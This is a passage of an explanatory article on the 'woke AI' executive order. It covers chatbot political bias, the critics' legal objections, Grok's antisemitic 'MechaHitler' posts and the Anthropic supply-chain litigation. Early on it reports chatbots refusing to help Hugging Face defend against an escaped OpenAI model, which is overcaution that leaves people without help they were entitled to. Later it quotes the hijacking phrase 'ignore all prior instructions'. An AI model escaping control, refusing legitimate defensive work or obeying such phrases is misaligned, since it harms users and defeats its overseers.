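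A chatbot can develop a political lean without anyone intending it, through skewed training text, like-minded raters or overcaution. Michigan Public reported in July 2025 that, according to AI scholars, there was no proof that anyone had intentionally designed a major chatbot to give liberal answers and censor conservative ones. The answer also depends on how the user frames the question and which part of the internet the chatbot is summarizing.

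Krishnan seems to accept an innocent explanation of this kind in other settings. He told Quinn about a recent incident in which the company Hugging Face, under attack by an escaped OpenAI model, asked leading American chatbots to help defend it. They refused because the request looked dangerous, and Hugging Face had to use a Chinese model. Krishnan complained of "way too aggressive refusal rates" but attributed them to companies playing it safe or misjudging the balance between attack and defense, and didn't suggest any ill intent toward Hugging Face. Some refusals that conservatives blame on politics may have similar causes.

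Ball was more confident, saying on the podcast that "we have absolutely seen" DEI or woke principles embedded in AI systems, but he offered no document or test to support this. Proof of intent would have to come from inside a company, in system prompts, instructions to raters or internal messages. Such proof sometimes becomes public, as when xAI disclosed that it had told Grok not to fear offending the "politically correct". Google's admission about Gemini is more mixed evidence of intent, because the company intended the diversity but not the results.

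In a middle case, which may be the most common by now, a developer reads the study by Westwood and colleagues, learns that people of both parties find its chatbot left-leaning, and does nothing. The developer can hardly claim it had no remedy, because a short instruction would reduce the perceived slant. It has knowingly tolerated a lean, but that probably isn't the same as intentionally encoding one.

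Krishnan's advice to developers is hard to reconcile when a slant comes from the training data. A developer who follows "Don't put a thumb on the scale" leaves the slant in place. To "remove bias from all of our models," the developer has to add an instruction or train the model further, and in doing so decide where the center is. A developer can follow both pieces of advice only by treating a correction toward the center as different in kind from a push to one side, and people who disagree about where the center is will disagree about which changes count as corrections.

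Transparency is the strongest part of Krishnan's case. A published system prompt lets users judge a correction for themselves, and it is one of the few things that can reveal a developer's intent when test scores can't. OMB lets agencies request one but doesn't require them to.

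## What do critics object to, and what are the replies?

Critics attacked the order from the day Trump signed it. Krishnan is not known to have answered any of them publicly, so the replies come from legal scholars, the order's own text and supporters outside the White House.

### Free speech

Edward Markey, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, called the order "patently unconstitutional" in letters to the heads of leading AI companies on 23 July 2025 and urged the companies to fight it (Senator Markey's office, 2025). He pointed out that many of them hold federal contracts worth millions or billions of dollars, so a vague demand for neutrality gives them a strong financial reason to keep their chatbots from producing anything that would upset the administration. The law professor Genevieve Lakier told Roose, in *The chat-bot culture wars are here*, that the order looked like "an unconstitutional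 act of jawboning", meaning government pressure on private companies to change what they publish.

The legal question is how far the government's conditions reach. The First Amendment stops the government from suppressing private speech because it dislikes the viewpoint. But the government may take sides when it speaks for itself. For example, it can pay for posters against smoking without paying for posters in favor of it. It has similar freedom when it buys things for its own use.

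Frazier, Rozenshtein and DiResta (2025), in *Renée DiResta and Alan Rozenshtein on the 'Woke AI' Executive Order*, discussed what conditions the government may attach to its money. Rozenshtein, a law professor, started with *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991). In that case, the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that the government could fund family planning services on the condition that the funded program not counsel patients about abortion, even though such counseling is protected speech. In other cases, the Court rejected conditions that reached further. For example, the government could not require groups that received money to fight AIDS abroad to adopt the government's position on a separate issue. More recently, according to FIRE, a free speech organization, a federal court partly blocked an earlier Trump order on DEI because the order limited speech "outside the scope of the federal funding".

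On this reasoning, an agency may require that the chatbot its employees use contain no hidden political instructions, but it may not refuse to buy that chatbot because the same company sells a progressive one to the public. The order does only the first, which is why Rozenshtein thought it would be very hard to challenge. In a written analysis quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Evaluating the 'Woke AI' Executive Order* (2025), he also called the order "likely constitutional." He has since taken a job at Anthropic, according to the show notes for Rozenshtein, Frazier and Kraus's *Rapid Response on the AI Preemption Executive Order*.

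He also saw little legal risk in relying on disclosure. Courts are wary of laws that compel companies to speak, but they allow required disclosures that are factual and uncontroversial, such as the ingredients on a food label. The text of a system prompt is a matter of fact, and a buyer has an obvious reason to want to see it.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, called the order "heavy-handed censorship." It conceded that the government may choose to buy only services that reflect its views, but argued that the government may not use that power to shape what everyone else gets. Rozenshtein agreed that large effects on ordinary users would strengthen a First Amendment challenge, but he didn't expect them, since a vendor can change the system prompt for one customer alone.

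The critics' best evidence on this point is a City Journal article by Christopher Rufo, a conservative activist who supports the order and helped Sacks define "woke AI" for it. Rufo explained the theory behind the order, which is that "Washington has an enormous influence over technology companies via contracting", so its requirements will shape the whole industry. If that was the aim, the order was meant to affect more than the software on federal computers. A court might still give little weight to a magazine article by an outside adviser, particularly if vendors can comply by selling the government a separate version.

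No company is known to have sued over the order. Rozenshtein and Lakier expected this, since a company hoping for a large federal contract has little to gain from suing the government.

### Vague standards and cautious companies

Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, told Roose that the order sets "a really vague standard" that no provider could meet. Critics worry that officials will interpret it according to their own politics.

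In July 2025 Missouri's Republican attorney general, Andrew Bailey, wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta to complain about how their chatbots had ranked the last five presidents on antisemitism. According to Brookings' *Trump's executive orders politicize AI* (2025), the chatbots had put Trump last, and Bailey accused them of disregarding "objective historical facts". Such a ranking is an opinion, whichever president comes last. Bailey was not acting under the federal order, but a contracting officer could also mistake an opinion for a factual error, and a later administration could do so with the opposite political bias. R Street, a free-market think tank, warned that the definitions would shift as different parties took office and targeted different speech.

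Industry made a more technical complaint. The Business Software Alliance, whose members include Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle, told GSA that its draft contract terms relied on vague standards and were hard to implement. It argued that LLMs produce answers by probability and can never be perfectly accurate, and asked GSA to require commercially reasonable efforts instead. This account comes from 商傳媒's *川普政府打擊「覺醒AI」偏見 科技業質疑監管可行性* (2026), a Taiwanese digest of American press reports. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and others still had major objections in August, including to the unbiased AI principles.

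GSA's softer final clause gave critics much of what they wanted. The Pentagon kept the principles, but an attachment to its October memo suggests defining their key terms in contracts, according to Harper. That is a sensible reply to the complaint about vagueness, although each buyer must write the definitions. The same guidance acknowledges that a contractor further from the original developer will usually have less information to hand over. A small firm reselling another company's model may struggle to show how it was trained.

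Some critics worry that companies would change their public chatbots to keep their government contracts. Jim Secreto, a Commerce Department official under President Biden, thought companies would feel strong pressure to censor themselves. In *Trump's order to block 'woke' AI in government*, an Associated Press story carried by The Star, he compared the order to China's use of state power to stamp out disfavored views, though he called the American method "softer". The Brennan Center's *How Trump’s AI Policy Could Compromise the Technology* (2025) described how a company could block questions about climate change, instruct its model to play down the effects of climate change, or have it treat Trump's executive orders as an authoritative source. A student researching climate change would then probably get much the same answers as an employee of the Environmental Protection Agency.

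Neil Chilson, a Republican former chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission, rejected the comparison with China in the same Associated Press story. Chinese regulators approve models before release and require them to filter out banned subjects, while Trump's order doesn't require companies to produce or withhold any particular answer. Chilson said the order "doesn't even prohibit an ideological agenda", only an undisclosed one, and called it "pretty light touch". He describes the disclosure exception fairly but overlooks the truth-seeking principle.

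There is no documented case of a company changing a public chatbot because of the order. The day after the signing, OpenAI said it believed ChatGPT was already consistent with the order, and Microsoft declined to comment. OpenAI and Anthropic both published tests of political bias later in 2025, but the tests don't show that either company altered a model to please the government.

The lack of a documented case of self-censorship offers little reassurance, because outsiders would struggle to detect it. A company that quietly softened its chatbot's answers on race would have no reason to announce it, and users would notice only that the answers had changed, as they do with every new model. Critics also worry about the precedents. Roose noted that Meta ended its fact-checking program and YouTube allowed more election denial after years of Republican pressure, and that critics saw both changes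 as capitulation.

### Work against discrimination

Civil rights groups argue that the order discourages companies from correcting discriminatory patterns that LLMs pick up from their training text. According to EFF, the models are more likely to recommend convicting people of color, suggest tougher sentences for them and match them with lower-status jobs. EFF argues that correcting such errors makes a model more accurate, and that this matters more when agencies use the models in decisions about housing, health care or personal freedom. Alejandra Montoya-Boyer of the Leadership Conference, a civil rights coalition, told the Associated Press that "there's no such thing as woke AI", only AI that discriminates and AI that works for everyone.

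The Brennan Center sees a military risk in leaving bias uncorrected. Language models tend to associate words such as "Black" and "Muslim" with anger, and they make more mistakes in Arabic and Urdu than in English. An intelligence analyst relying on an uncorrected model might mistake civilians for threats.

The order's text supports a partial reply. Its definition of DEI includes discriminating by race or sex, so the order can hardly require a vendor to leave discrimination in place. A model that rates identical job applications differently because of the applicants' names is also inaccurate, which conflicts with the truth-seeking principle, so a vendor that fixes the model is complying with the order. Some of EFF's examples also concern products outside the order's main rule, including image generators and the software that police use to predict crime.

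But the same definition lists "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" among the concepts that should not go into a model. An engineer proposing to test for racial disparities will probably use those words, and a cautious legal department might well ask for a different project. Gemini's pictures showed that a company can overcorrect for bias, and the order condemns this at length. Gizmodo's *Can ‘MechaHitler’ Pass Trump’s Anti-Woke AI Test?* observed that the order never mentions the biases against people of color that many models display. A vendor would therefore learn much more from the order about avoiding overcorrection than about reducing those biases.

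### Can any model be neutral?

The critics' philosophical objection is that the order demands something impossible. Rozenshtein said in the discussion with Frazier and colleagues that no technically neutral option exists, because a model trained on human writing inherits a worldview. People usually use "neutrality" to mean a broad tolerance of different opinions. He thought it perfectly reasonable for a democratic government to want such tolerance, but it is also a value judgment, and it isn't neutral about intolerance. In his view, Gemini's pictures failed because the model served its users badly, not because it lacked neutrality.

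Renée DiResta, who studies online platforms at Georgetown University, raised the problem of disputed facts. Many people on the right, for example, have been misled into believing that vaccines cause autism. They will think a chatbot is slanted if it corrects them, but treating the question as open would be inaccurate. In such cases, the truth-seeking principle clearly requires the chatbot to state the facts, even if that makes it look less neutral.

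Rufo agreed in City Journal that every AI company builds its models on some set of values, and wrote that the only question is which. He singled out Anthropic, which publishes a "constitution" of principles for its Claude models, and wrote that many people consider its AI the most left-wing. The evidence doesn't support that ranking very well. Americans surveyed by Westwood and colleagues rated OpenAI's models the most slanted. A later *Washington Post* analysis, as summarized by 商傳媒, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments on almost all of about 29 sensitive issues. Claude Opus 4.8 did so 43% of the time and presented both sides 47% of the time, though it never gave only the right-leaning view.

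If Rufo is right that neutrality is itself a choice of values, the order's demand for "ideological neutrality" needs a narrower meaning. Rozenshtein and DiResta found one by separating the preamble's attack on DEI from the order's binding rules. DiResta joked that the second half of the order works like the phrase used to hijack chatbots, "ignore all prior instructions". On their reading, the binding rules require only honesty about facts and no hidden political steering. A developer can do that without solving any philosophical problem, but doing it reliably is harder. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, told Roose that controlling a chatbot's many subtle answers is still "a leading-edge technical problem".

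Jain doesn't accept that the preamble is harmless. In a *Washington Post* article reprinted by Jewish World Review, he argued that the order takes sides because it rules out some left-leaning views and no right-leaning ones. He suspected that officials would call any information about transgender care "woke". The narrow reading fits the text better, and OMB followed it when it left DEI out of its guidance. But Jain's objection is about the people who will apply the text, and a future OMB could put DEI back in.

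### Biased chatbots without a government remedy

Markey called the effort "factually baseless" because he thought Republicans were mistaking accurate answers for bias. His claim goes too far, because Democrats in the study by Westwood and colleagues also perceived a left slant in the models' answers. Some of the order's critics never denied the slant.

Elizabeth Nolan Brown, an editor at the magazine *Reason*, made the libertarian case in *The Great Black Pope and Asian Nazi Debacle of 2024* (2024), more than a year before the order. She accepted that chatbots aren't neutral and perhaps can't be, citing among other examples Gemini's strong disagreement with the claim that charity helps the needy better than social security does. Her remedy was competition. If ChatGPT leans one way and Grok another, people can choose between them, much as they choose among newspapers. She thought politicians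 would make things worse, and cited demands by Republican officials for Google's internal documents.

R Street took a similar view of the order, judging it unlikely to violate the First Amendment or change the market much, but warning that letting the government decide what counts as ideological bias set a dangerous precedent. It also thought the administration was focusing on the smaller problem, because a private company's choice of values binds nobody else, while a law Colorado had passed against "algorithmic discrimination" would regulate private companies directly.

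Competition works well as a remedy for the public, because a citizen who dislikes one chatbot can open another. It only partly helps a federal agency, which usually has to pick a product for thousands of employees and so needs some standard for choosing. Accuracy and openness are reasonable standards, but libertarian critics can fairly ask why they required a presidential order about ideology when ordinary contract terms on quality might have been enough.

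### Grok and equal treatment

Critics doubted from the start that the administration would apply the order to its allies. In July 2025, weeks before the signing, xAI's chatbot Grok posted antisemitic comments on X, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". DiResta linked the posts to a new instruction in Grok's system prompt not to shy away from politically incorrect claims as long as they were well substantiated. Days later, xAI announced a Defense Department contract worth up to $200 million.

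The contract is weaker evidence of favoritism than it first appears, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google received Pentagon agreements with the same ceiling that month, and all four agreements predate the order. Markey also cited a Grok post saying that xAI had tried to train it to appeal to the right. Chatbots' statements about their own training are unreliable, so the post proves little. DiResta gave xAI credit for publishing Grok's system prompts, which is the kind of openness the order rewards.

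Publishing the prompt doesn't make praise for Hitler truthful, though, and the government expanded its use of Grok despite the complaint from the coalition that included Hickok's group. The order also cites Gemini's pictures of popes and Vikings from 17 months earlier but leaves out Grok's posts from the month it was issued, which are an equally vivid example of a developer's instruction going wrong.

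Neither Rozenshtein nor DiResta assumed that xAI would keep its advantage. Musk had by then fallen out with Trump, and DiResta thought the administration's "sheer pettiness" could count against any company. This is still a concern about selective enforcement, but it is harder to predict which companies would be targeted.

### Anthropic and the word "woke"

In early 2026 Trump applied the label "woke" to a dispute over how the Pentagon could use AI. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance, saying that AI was not yet reliable enough for such weapons and that domestic surveillance violated fundamental rights. Huamani (2026) reported in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* that, after months of failed negotiations, Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the company in February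 of endangering national security. According to 商傳媒, Trump called Anthropic a woke company of the radical left and told agencies to stop using its technology.

Hegseth then designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, a label that bars its products from military work. By March, the Treasury and other agencies had begun removing Claude. Axios' *White House readies executive order to weed out Anthropic* reported that the administration was preparing a new order to formalize the removal.

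There is no sign that the government invoked the "woke AI" order against Anthropic. The order would have been a poor fit because it deals with political judgments hidden in a model's answers, whereas Anthropic had stated its limits openly. It also gives vendors time to fix a breach and makes exceptions for national security systems. The episode does support the complaint about vagueness, because it shows how broadly the president was willing to use "woke", a word in the order's title that the order never defines.

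The courts have so far split on whether the government was punishing Anthropic for its opinions. On 27 August 2026 Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, ruled that it was. She struck down one of the two designations and blocked both Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order that military contractors stop doing business with the company. AP's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reported that the government was expected to fight the decision. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation 2–1 and rejected the retaliation claim, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude's design to keep it from doing authorized military work.

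Neither court ruled on the "woke AI" order, but their decisions suggest how a case about it might go. A vendor that lost a contract over its chatbot's political answers could cite Lin to argue that the government was punishing a viewpoint. The government would reply, as it did in Washington, that it had a practical reason to distrust the product. That reply would be more convincing if the government relied on test results showing false or slanted answers than if it relied on a screenshot that had angered the president.

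Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling puts American companies at risk of punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The court had not decided by 20 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, published that day, Morse (2026) considered a rehearing likely because the court had reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. Trump had said by August that he no longer saw Anthropic as a national security threat, according to 商傳媒, but the September ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems.
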